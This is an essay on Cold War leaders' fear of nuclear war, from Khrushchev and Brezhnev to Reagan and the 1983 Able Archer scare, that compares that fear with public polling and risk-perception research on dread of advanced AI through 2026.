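Khrushchev started the crisis despite his fear. In the recordings he made for his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, he said he "constantly feared" that the Americans would capture the ships carrying warheads to Cuba. At that stage he seems to have been more afraid of getting caught than of war.

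Kennedy and Khrushchev's caution could not remove all of the danger. In a 2008 report for the United States Institute of Peace, the journalist Michael Dobbs writes that the real risk of war came less from their decisions than from events they did not control. Fidel Castro was also afraid, but of an American invasion, and he urged Khrushchev to respond to one with a nuclear strike.

### Brezhnev in the exercise of 1972

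Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, was visibly terrified by a simulated nuclear war, according to General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed Danilevich for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon study, as the Cold War was ending and just after.

In 1972 the Soviet General Staff briefed Brezhnev and other leaders on the likely results of an American first strike. It would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 percent of industry, and leave the armed forces with a thousandth of their former strength. The exercise included three real missile launches with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev was supposed to press the button. Danilevich, who was standing close by, recalled that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, several times whether this was definitely just an exercise.

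Danilevich described the scene twenty years later, and he is the only witness quoted. His account is at least consistent with what he had told the same interviewer in 1990, that Brezhnev trembled during exercises.

This fear did not obviously lead to restraint. The General Staff never published the study's summary, which Danilevich had written, because it might damage morale. For later studies, analysts adjusted their models to predict less destruction, for instance by assuming that more warheads would fail. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions so much that he left them to the defense minister and let the ministry decide how many weapons it needed. The buildup sped up again in 1975 and 1976, and Danilevich said that nobody making those decisions considered what using the weapons would do. He did not connect Brezhnev's fright with the SALT I accords, though both came in 1972.

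Brezhnev avoided the subject much as Frank Fremont-Smith thought American civil defense officials were doing in 1950. Unlike Kennedy, who had to decide within days what to do about the missiles in Cuba, Brezhnev could finish the exercise and hand the subject to someone else.

According to Danilevich, Castro pressed Moscow in the early 1980s to take a harder line against the United States, up to and including nuclear strikes. He changed his position considerably when Soviet officers gave him a frightening description of what the fallout from such strikes would do to Cuba.

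### Reagan's dislike of deterrence and the missile shield

Reagan disliked deterrence long before he became president. Edwards (2018), in *"1983" and "The Brink" Review*, writes that Reagan had talked of abolishing nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and that mutual assured destruction reminded him of a Mexican standoff. In 1979 he visited the underground command center in Colorado that watched for a missile attack. Martin Anderson, an adviser who went with him, recalled how struck Reagan was to learn that the country could track an incoming missile but could not stop it. In a radio address in April 1982, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." He was then building more nuclear weapons, which he thought would make the Soviets negotiate.

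On March 23, 1983, partly out of fear of nuclear war, Reagan asked scientists to develop a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative, and Reagan guessed in his diary that it might take twenty years or more. It also had less personal origins. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended a closer look at missile defense that February, while Congress was resisting the MX missile.

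Reagan wanted his missile shield to end mutual vulnerability, but Soviet leaders thought it would help the United States start a nuclear war. No likely defense could stop thousands of warheads at once, but one might stop the few left after accurate new American missiles had destroyed most of the Soviet arsenal. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles quotes Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, who later told Secretary of State Shultz that the threat was "clear almost to the point of being primitive."

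### What Reagan wrote in the fall of 1983

Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, describes watching a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on October 10, almost six weeks before the public saw it. His comment that the film was "very effective & left me greatly depressed" is quoted more often than the rest of the entry. He noted that ABC had sold none of its 25 advertising spots "& I can see why," and he could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes." His own reaction was "one of our having to do all we can to have a ..." and "to see there is never a nuclear war."

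The film clearly upset Reagan, but in the same entry he came to the conclusion he had held before seeing it. Two weeks later he wrote that the American ambassador in Moscow had confirmed his belief that the Soviets "wont really negotiate on arms reductions" without further American action.

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO headquarters practiced the change from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the script, Orange, the enemy, attacked with conventional and chemical weapons, and Blue, representing NATO, used nuclear weapons against fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. This failed to stop the attack, so Blue used more, and the exercise ended on schedule. Able Archer took place every year, but *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) lists several features of the 1983 exercise that were not routine. The exercise followed larger maneuvers for which the United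 States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. The staffs also practiced new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and participants sometimes mistakenly called bomber flights "strikes."

Reagan spent most of that week traveling in Asia. On November 16, two days after he got home, he wrote about setting up a channel to the Soviets outside the bureaucracy. In his entry for November 18, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them, though "without being in any way soft on them." He added, "What the h--l have they got that anyone would want."

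On the same day, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed Reagan on the complete American plan for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience." Edwards says the briefing was about Soviet fears of an American attack, but in his diary Reagan connected those fears with a separate conversation with Shultz. Reagan had asked for the war plan in October 1981, so neither *The Day After* nor the exercise had prompted the request. In the same entry, he dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda that his administration would "take over" to justify "what we're doing." On the day ABC broadcast it, he wrote that he missed his wife and had watched the Errol Flynn film *Robin Hood*, but he did not mention *The Day After*.

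### From the January speech to the 1987 treaty

On January 16, 1984, Reagan gave a speech on relations with the Soviet Union that was much friendlier than his earlier ones. He said the two countries had common interests, above all in avoiding war and reducing arms. He imagined an American couple, Jim and Sally, sheltering from the rain with a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, and finding that they had plenty to talk about.

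He was still unsure how frightened the Soviets were. In March he met his ambassador to Moscow with a question printed on an index card, quoted by Jones: "Do you think Soviet leaders really fear us," or was "all the huffing and puffing" propaganda? On June 14 he wrote in his diary that he still believed, with some reason, that the Soviets meant harm, but that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat." He wanted to meet their leader and find out. The National Security Archive (2013), which reproduces the entry, suggests that he had weighed the "stunning array of indicators" in a CIA memo about Soviet behavior, but the memo is dated June 19, five days after the entry.

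Reagan got his meeting after Gorbachev came to power. At Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, the two men came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep its missile defense research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed. Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons had drawn him toward abolishing them, but it was also part of the reason for his attachment to missile defense, which kept him from making the agreement.

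Early in 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate over the missiles in Europe separately from Reagan's planned missile shield, and that December he and Reagan signed the treaty abolishing those missiles. Protest may have helped prompt the original proposal to abolish them in 1981, but Gorbachev's concession made the agreement possible.

### Did fear reverse Reagan's policy?

The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that between the fall of 1983 and the January speech, Reagan moved from confrontation with the Soviet Union toward reassurance and talks, mainly because he feared nuclear war. On her account, he already dreaded an accidental nuclear war, and *The Day After*, the war plan briefing and Able Archer made one seem much more real to him.

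Her best point is that the speech came fourteen months before Gorbachev took office, so Reagan was not simply responding to a more agreeable Soviet leader.

But Reagan had shown interest in talking before the fall of 1983. In April 1981, while recovering from an assassination attempt, he wrote a personal letter to Brezhnev, and that November he proposed abolishing the European missiles. In January 1983 he approved a strategy that included negotiation alongside military and economic pressure. In February he met the Soviet ambassador privately for about two hours. Miles points out that even in the "evil empire" speech of March 8, Reagan said he hoped nuclear arsenals would one day disappear. The January 1984 speech looks more like a change in tone and emphasis than a reversal.

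Reagan's advisers had changed too. Shultz, who favored talks, had been secretary of state since 1982, and William Clark, a hard-liner, left as national security adviser in October 1983. Reagan also faced an election in November 1984, and he had good reason to sound peaceful because many voters considered him too warlike. He gave another explanation in the speech itself, saying that the country was "in the strongest position in years" to work with Moscow. If he meant it, he was carrying out his original plan to rearm first and negotiate later.

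Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were afraid, and neither the election nor the military buildup explains why. He could have sounded friendlier in public without believing it. The diary supports part of Fischer's argument but points to a slightly different cause. Reagan had dreaded nuclear war for years, but this had not stopped him from building more weapons, because he thought only the Soviets might start one. By November 1983 he was taking seriously the idea that they thought the same about him, and talking might reassure them when more weapons would not.

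Reagan wrote in his 1990 memoir that he had learned "something surprising" during his first three years in office: many Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike. He said he learned this from his experience with Soviet leaders and with other heads of state who knew them, and he did not mention the exercise.

This change did not produce an agreement by itself. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, and little came of Reagan's offers while Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, were alive. Fischer's thesis can help explain why Reagan was ready to negotiate with Gorbachev, but the 1987 treaty also depended on Gorbachev.

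### The dispute over Able Archer

Some historians believe Soviet leaders mistook Able Archer for the start of a real attack and considered striking first. The story comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that on November 8 or 9 Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram wrongly reporting an alert at American bases.

The Soviet military certainly reacted to the exercise, putting aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and raising the readiness of some missile units. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, saw signs of this and decided not to raise American readiness in return. He later became convinced that the two countries had narrowly avoided war.

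In May 1984 the CIA concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The estimate's author, Fritz Ermarth, thought they were "just rattling their pots and pans." Perroots complained about this conclusion when he retired in 1989, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, reviewed the question. In its February 1990 report, the board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger," and that Soviet commanders may have been seriously worried that the exercise was a cover for an attack. It criticized the CIA for being too relaxed. History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified. Reagan was really scared* calls the report the strongest evidence that the danger was real, because only the board's staff had seen all the American intelligence files. But the board admitted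 that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge," and it had no access to Soviet archives.

Using records from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and other former Soviet allies, Miles (2020) found that their intelligence services knew the script for Able Archer in advance and calmly described it as a rehearsal. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership, held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner disaster in September, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram, and the Soviet alert ended on November 9, just as NATO's script reached the use of nuclear weapons, which would have been unlikely if anyone had expected a real attack.

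The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published evidence on the other side. On November 19, 1983, the Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. Andropov was governing from a hospital bed, so the Politburo's minutes may not cover the important conversations, though Miles reports that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits. Some Soviet officers who said they had never heard of Able Archer may have known it only as part of a larger series of exercises, Autumn Forge. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not remember the name Able Archer, but he considered Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises.

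Both sides cite General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces. Miles quotes him saying that commanders knew NATO was not really planning a nuclear attack. In the interview the Archive published, Yesin added that they "couldn't fully eliminate the chance." He also recalled that missile commanders received news of the exercise every six to eight hours and that senior officers were nervous.

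Miles argues convincingly that Soviet leaders did not come close to launching an attack, and even the Archive found no evidence of an imminent launch. His case is weaker if he means that the episode was harmless. American intelligence records released in 2021 describe a Soviet air commander in Eastern Europe ordering his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. A local accident or an American alert could have made those preparations much more dangerous, whatever the Politburo thought.

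Miles's findings weaken Fischer's thesis less than one might expect, because Reagan could have acted on a false belief about Soviet fear. A bigger problem for the thesis is that Reagan did not mention Able Archer in his diary entries for November 16 and 18. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in 2009 that he and Reagan had discussed the Soviet reaction several times during the Asia trip. McFarlane was recalling conversations from 26 years earlier, so his account is useful but not enough on its own to support the thesis.

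### When fear made war more likely

Andropov wanted to avoid nuclear war, and in 1981, when he still ran the KGB, he told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss" American preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting project was called RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. In February 1983 Moscow told KGB stations abroad to watch for signs such as unusual activity at blood banks and civil defense shelters, and to report on some of them every two weeks.

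Gordievsky said officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Leaders worried enough to ask for such reports could become more worried by reading them. According to the 1990 review, this cycle helped cause the war scare. Miles disagrees, because RYaN was mostly an unfinished computer project that Soviet intelligence officials did not yet trust. Its list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986. But some stations were sending reports by October 1983, so Moscow was at least collecting alarming information before it had a reliable way to judge it.

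The United States deliberately added to Soviet fears. Its aircraft repeatedly flew toward Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. A secret official history later said these operations were "calculated to induce paranoia, and they did." After American naval aircraft apparently crossed a disputed Soviet-held island chain in April 1983, Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any further intruders, according to the National Security Archive. On September 1 a Soviet pilot shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet officials said they had taken it for a spy plane. That November the Politburo decided not to shoot down foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace.

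Fear of a surprise attack also made both sides want to be able to launch quickly. Missiles from the United States took about thirty minutes to reach the Soviet Union, but Andropov believed the Pershing IIs in West Germany would take about six. A country whose missiles or leaders might not survive a first strike has a reason to launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors detect an attack, before any warheads land. This makes a surprise attack less tempting, but a faulty sensor could then start a war.

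Danilevich said that for years Soviet planners' main fear was "to be late for a first strike." After the 1972 study showed how terrible an American attack would be, they planned to use as many weapons as possible in a first strike, because they thought whoever struck first would win. They later turned to launching under attack. History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that almost everyone interviewed for the Pentagon study had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Fear of losing their weapons led these planners to prepare to act quickly, unlike the leaders Blight describes, who slowed down because they feared losing control.

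American officials faced the same pressure during a false alarm on November 9, 1979. At three in the morning, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a telephone call reporting that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. According to Robert Gates's account, which Jones retells, Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation and was convinced the United States had to hit back. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The false alarm came from a training exercise that someone had loaded into the warning computers.

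On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgment. Miles takes this as a sign that Soviet commanders did not really expect an attack. If they had been as frightened as Andropov's instructions to the KGB implied, Petrov would have had a harder time persuading them to ignore the warning.

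## Why nuclear war may have been easier to dread than advanced AI

Brezhnev's generals could give him numerical estimates of what an American attack would do to the Soviet Union. Nobody could give a leader a comparable briefing on advanced AI. Researchers disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe at all, and those who believe a catastrophe is possible describe several different kinds. This is one of at least seven differences that might make nuclear war easier to dread.

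| | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past event | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with survivors and photographs | No comparable disaster |
| Picture of the harm | A mushroom cloud over a city | Many scenarios and no standard image |
| Mechanism | Blast, heat and radiation | In dispute, and partly dependent on systems not yet built |
| Enemy | A rival superpower | Unclear: the AI, its makers or its users |
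| Onset | About 30 minutes' warning, or less | Sudden in some scenarios, gradual in others |
| Everyday use | None | A product that more than a billion people use |
| Experts | Agree on what a bomb does to a city | Disagree on whether a catastrophe is possible |

Anyone who already believes that people fear AI less than nuclear war can easily list differences like these, but it is harder to show that people do fear it less and that these differences are the reason.

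### Slovic's map of risks

Beginning in the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on several scales, and found that two dimensions accounted for most of the differences. Hazards high on dread seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Hazards high on unfamiliarity, which Slovic called unknown risk, are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to do harm. On his 1987 map of 81 hazards, nuclear war was at the high extreme of dread but near the middle on unfamiliarity. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* points out that people also thought nuclear war fairly improbable.

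Advanced AI ought to score higher than nuclear war on unfamiliarity, but its score on dread is harder to guess. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of AI and 1,003 other risks on nine such scales. Slovic's two dimensions did not separate cleanly. One dimension, made up largely of dread and fatality, had a correlation of 0.82 with how risky people considered something. It was also related to ratings of how new or unknown a risk was, at least as strongly as the second dimension was. The study examined the overall pattern rather than AI in particular, but its results make it unsafe to assume that unfamiliarity adds to fear of AI separately from dread.

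### Polls that ask about both

Several polls have covered both threats by asking people what might cause human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens how concerned they were that each of nine things would "cause the end of the human race on Earth." A later YouGov survey (2025) asked Americans to pick the most likely causes of extinction from a list. The research organization Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name three causes without giving them a list.

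| Poll | Question | Nuclear weapons or war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023, 1,000 Americans | At least somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | 66% | 46% |
| Same poll | At least somewhat likely to end the human race | 70% | 44% |
| YouGov, August 2025, 1,128 Americans | Pick up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 55% | 16% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024, British adults | Name the three likeliest causes in the next 100 years | 42% | 9% |

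Nuclear war ranked above AI every time. Its lead was smallest when people rated each threat separately, and proportionally largest when they had to name threats unprompted. This resembles the surveys of teenagers in the 1980s, in which respondents reported more worry when given a list than when asked open questions. AI seems to come to mind less readily than nuclear war, but people take it fairly seriously when a pollster brings it up.

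The 2023 poll also suggests that Americans worried less about AI than about nuclear war mainly because they thought AI less likely to end the human race. One traditional definition treats perceived risk as the severity of an outcome multiplied by its likelihood. YouGov asked about the same outcome, extinction, in every case, so severity cannot explain the difference in concern. If AI were harder to dread even for people who thought it likely to kill everyone, the gap in concern should have been larger than the gap in perceived likelihood. It was smaller, at 20 points compared with 26. This is a rough test, because the percentages do not show whether the same people gave both answers.

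The seven differences may still matter. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Photographs of Hiroshima could therefore make nuclear war seem more probable as well as more horrible.

Other polls are harder to interpret. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports an August 2024 survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. Sixty percent saw AI as a significant threat and 58 percent saw nuclear weapons as a source of insecurity, but the questions were worded too differently for the near tie to mean much. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports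 that 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Someone could agree and still think nuclear war is far more dangerous than AI, because agreeing does not require ranking the risks.

### Victims and photographs

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that nuclear war was never as abstract as an AI takeover. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, schoolchildren saw the pictures, and in 1983 millions of people still remembered the bombing of Europe and Asia in the Second World War.

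In YouGov's 2023 poll, older and younger people were equally concerned about nuclear weapons, which suggests that personal memory is not what matters most. Photographs and history lessons may have been enough to cause concern, although Cold War Americans still described nuclear war in quite abstract terms despite the photographs.

Events can change which dangers people name in polls. In January 2022, 43 percent of Britons named nuclear war as one of the likeliest causes of human extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that 61 percent did, while the figures for other causes hardly moved. The invasion was frightening to watch, but it also gave people a sensible reason to think nuclear war had become more likely, so the poll doesn't show how much of the rise came from vivid news and how much from new information.

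People can become more worried about AI without a disaster like Hiroshima. The share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose from 7 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023, according to New Humanist, although no AI disaster had occurred. YouGov (2023) connects the rise with ChatGPT and with warnings of extinction in the news. Even after the rise, far fewer Britons named AI than had named nuclear war before the invasion of Ukraine.

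### Pictures and mechanisms

A campaigner against nuclear weapons could draw circles on a map of the audience's own city, but there is nothing similar to draw for AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that by "doom" some experts mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone trying to picture the last of these might think of a parliament that still meets but no longer decides anything, which is disturbing but not vivid.

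People evidently do not worry much about a threat that seems remote, even when they can picture it and its mechanism is known. An asteroid impact would be sudden, physicists understand how it would kill people, and films have shown what it might look like. Yet in the 2023 poll only 37 percent of Americans were concerned that one would end the human race, fewer than were concerned about AI.

Not being able to see how advanced AI would cause a catastrophe may affect whether people believe in the danger more than how they feel about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers skeptics by noting that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a danger must be imaginary because they cannot see how it would work, but it does not give them a reason to believe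 in the danger from AI. A campaigner who cannot explain how the harm would happen has to ask the audience to trust an expert or follow a long argument.

### Enemies and sudden attacks

During the Cold War, Americans and Soviets each had a rival government to fear. But few of the New York children Escalona studied blamed communism for the danger of war. Some parents worried about strontium-90 in milk, which came partly from their own government's nuclear tests.

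The marches against fallout are the best Cold War evidence that people can dread a threat without an enemy or a sudden attack. Fallout harmed people slowly and invisibly, and no doctor could say which children it would make ill. In these respects it was more like some of the gradual harms people expect from AI than like a missile strike. But scientists could measure fallout, which made it easier to dread.

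Climate change, like advanced AI, has no single enemy. It is also slow and largely a by-product of things people find useful. Yet in the Rethink Priorities survey, 58 percent of British adults named it as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 42 percent for nuclear weapons. A sudden threat may even be easier to forget, because nothing seems to happen between crises.

*Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, rejects the comparison between AI and a sudden nuclear attack, and suggests that AI's effects would be more like the uncertain chain of disruptions in a nuclear winter. If so, the precedent is discouraging for anyone hoping to raise the alarm, because Americans' worry about nuclear war hardly rose during Carl Sagan's nuclear winter campaign in late 1983.

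### A weapon and a product

Nuclear war may have been easier to dread because people use AI for everyday tasks, such as planning a vacation, and had no such use for nuclear warheads. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) both start from the finding, reported for many technologies, that people who consider something beneficial tend to consider it less risky. New Humanist similarly suggests that it is hard to rally people against a machine that might cure a relative's cancer.

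There was no sign in YouGov's 2023 poll that using AI made people fear it less. Among those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Concern about nuclear weapons was almost identical in the two groups, at 70 and 69 percent. Using the tools may not have caused the greater worry about AI, since frequent users may have been younger, and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and older to be concerned about AI.

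People also use AI more than they like it. In August 2025, YouGov found that 24 percent of Americans felt positive about AI and 38 percent felt negative. Twenty-five percent thought its benefits for society outweighed its drawbacks, while 36 percent thought the opposite. Much of this dislike comes from concerns other than extinction. Sixty-two percent expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, and using AI every day may mostly lead people to worry about ordinary problems like this one.

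Many Americans saw a benefit in the bomb too. They believed that it prevented a third world war, so getting rid of it would mean losing that protection.

### What experts agree on

By the 1960s, experts agreed on what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, though they disagreed about much else, including the value of shelters and the likelihood of war.

Experts disagree even more about AI. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calls any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." Most experts fall between them. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI, if built, would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years.

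*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. Skeptics may be less concerned because they have not studied the arguments, or some may have looked at them quickly and decided they were not worth more time. People who are already worried also have more reason to study them. Either way, a member of the public who hears one expert predict near-certain doom and another dismiss it has some excuse for waiting to see who is right.

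### Barriers borrowed from other fields

Trippenbach and colleagues think that people have trouble taking extinction by AI seriously for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts in which AI improves faster and faster seem unrealistic. They also pay less attention to information they cannot relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

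The research behind all three explanations comes from other subjects. The article cites work on cancer care and advertising to show that people avoid thoughts of death, general experiments on how people estimate growth, and studies of how people remember information about themselves. These findings may well apply to AI, but avoiding thoughts of death cannot explain why people would dread AI less than nuclear war, since both could kill them. The difficulty of estimating exponential growth is a better candidate because it matters more for AI than for nuclear war, where people could know that the Soviet Union had missiles without extrapolating a curve.

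In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short statements about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four statements at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Statements about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Statements about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which is some evidence against the idea that people turn away from any mention of mass death.

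The experiment shows which messages people preferred, but not why. Respondents may have rejected the extinction messages because they thought extinction unlikely, as both experts and the public did in surveys the article cites. A better test would first measure how likely and how bad people think extinction would be, as *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) did, and then check whether the messages still fail with people who consider it likely. A message that ranks last against others might also persuade people who hear only that one. In the large review of fear appeals, frightening messages worked on average.

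The article also overstates what frightening people about nuclear war achieved. It says *The Day After* changed public opinion and policy, but most studies found that viewers' policy views stayed the same.

### Reasons to expect more fear of AI

The main problem for the claim that nuclear war was easier to dread is that most adults seldom thought about it during the Cold War, even though all seven advantages in the table were present. Similarly, Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025) reports a YouGov poll in which 46 percent of Americans thought their country was likely to be involved in a nuclear war within ten years, but nothing like the freeze campaign has followed. Nuclear war may be easier to dread mainly in the sense that people readily call it dreadful when asked.

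*The Matrix* and *The Terminator* gave audiences images of hostile AI long before chatbots were widely used. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that such films make an AI takeover look like something that happens only in movies. There were films about nuclear war too, but their viewers knew that the missiles existed. The difference in dread may therefore depend less on the films than on whether people believe the threat is real, and that belief would change if AI systems began doing visible damage.

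Unfamiliarity could also make AI more frightening, as Slovic's work suggests. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared AI's possible effects on politics or the economy more than climate change or cyberterrorism. Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One* (2026) reports that fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one's death. The direct comparisons with nuclear war date from 2023 to 2025, so the gap between the two fears may have narrowed since. But these newer results cover harms such as unemployment, which is familiar and doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Unfamiliarity also doesn't easily explain why frequent users were more worried about extinction than people who had never tried AI.

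### The skeptics' explanation

Some skeptics think the difference in dread needs no explanation because AI deserves less dread than nuclear war. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that nuclear weapons are the only technology that has ever threatened humanity's existence. He thinks decades of films about them led people to expect an apocalypse from other technologies too. He counts AI as another false alarm, like the population bomb and peak oil.

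The list of false alarms proves less than Lewis suggests. Global nuclear war has not happened either, yet he still considers it a real danger because thousands of warheads on fast missiles could have killed hundreds of millions of people. His underlying objection is that AI has no comparable way of killing everyone. Mistaken predictions about food and oil cannot settle that question, because it depends on what future systems could do.

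Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* that AI had done nothing remotely similar to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This is a fair reason to fear today's AI less than today's missiles, but past damage is a poor guide to a new technology, since nuclear weapons had not killed anyone in war before August 6, 1945. Eisikovits also wrote that AI was far from being able to plan the intermediate steps that a catastrophe would require. That claim is much less convincing now that AI agents plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

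If LeCun is right about the odds, the public ranks the two threats correctly in polls but may still worry too little about them. The median estimate in the 2023 survey was a 5 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI. That could be lower than the chance of a nuclear war and still justify more attention than most people give to either threat.

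## Nuclear-era patterns in the response to AI, 2023 to 2026

By the fall of 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. In the early 1980s, majorities expressed similar alarm about nuclear war, but few people acted on it. The response to AI looks similar so far, except that many people have organized against the data centers that run it.

### What people tell pollsters

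Many Americans thought AI might destroy humanity even before researchers at AI companies issued their warnings in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53 percent of 1,770 adults thought this at least somewhat likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which reports a Politico poll, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) give newer figures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) report answers to similar questions about the pace of development, asked seven months apart.

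| Poll of American adults | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First for Politico, September 13–15, 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30, 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
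| Pew, February 2026 | Pace of AI | 63% too quick |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | Pace of AI | 64% too fast |

The figures rise steadily across the first three rows, but the questions also became easier to agree with. Someone who expects humanity to survive AI can still be somewhat concerned that it "could potentially threaten human survival." In the Politico poll, 26 of the 63 percentage points came from people who called the risk only moderate.

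YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026. The share among conservatives barely changed, from 45 percent to 44 percent.

Pew and AP-NORC got nearly the same result, which is surprising because the September warnings came between the two polls. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and Pew let people say they were not sure, which 16 percent did. But Quinnipiac also found little change since March in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *The Day After* had a similarly small effect in 1983, when worry about nuclear war had already risen before the broadcast. These AI questions were not about extinction, so fear of extinction could have increased without affecting the answers.

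Many people worry about more immediate harms. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), was most concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Robert Coles's complaint about surveys of nuclear fear applies here too. A poll about extinction can show that people worry about it when asked, but not that it matters more to them than their wages.

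### Worry and action

SmarterArticles describes a reader who learns that a safety researcher puts the odds of human extinction above one in ten and then, perhaps within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email. In the October 2025 survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. About one in four Americans use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

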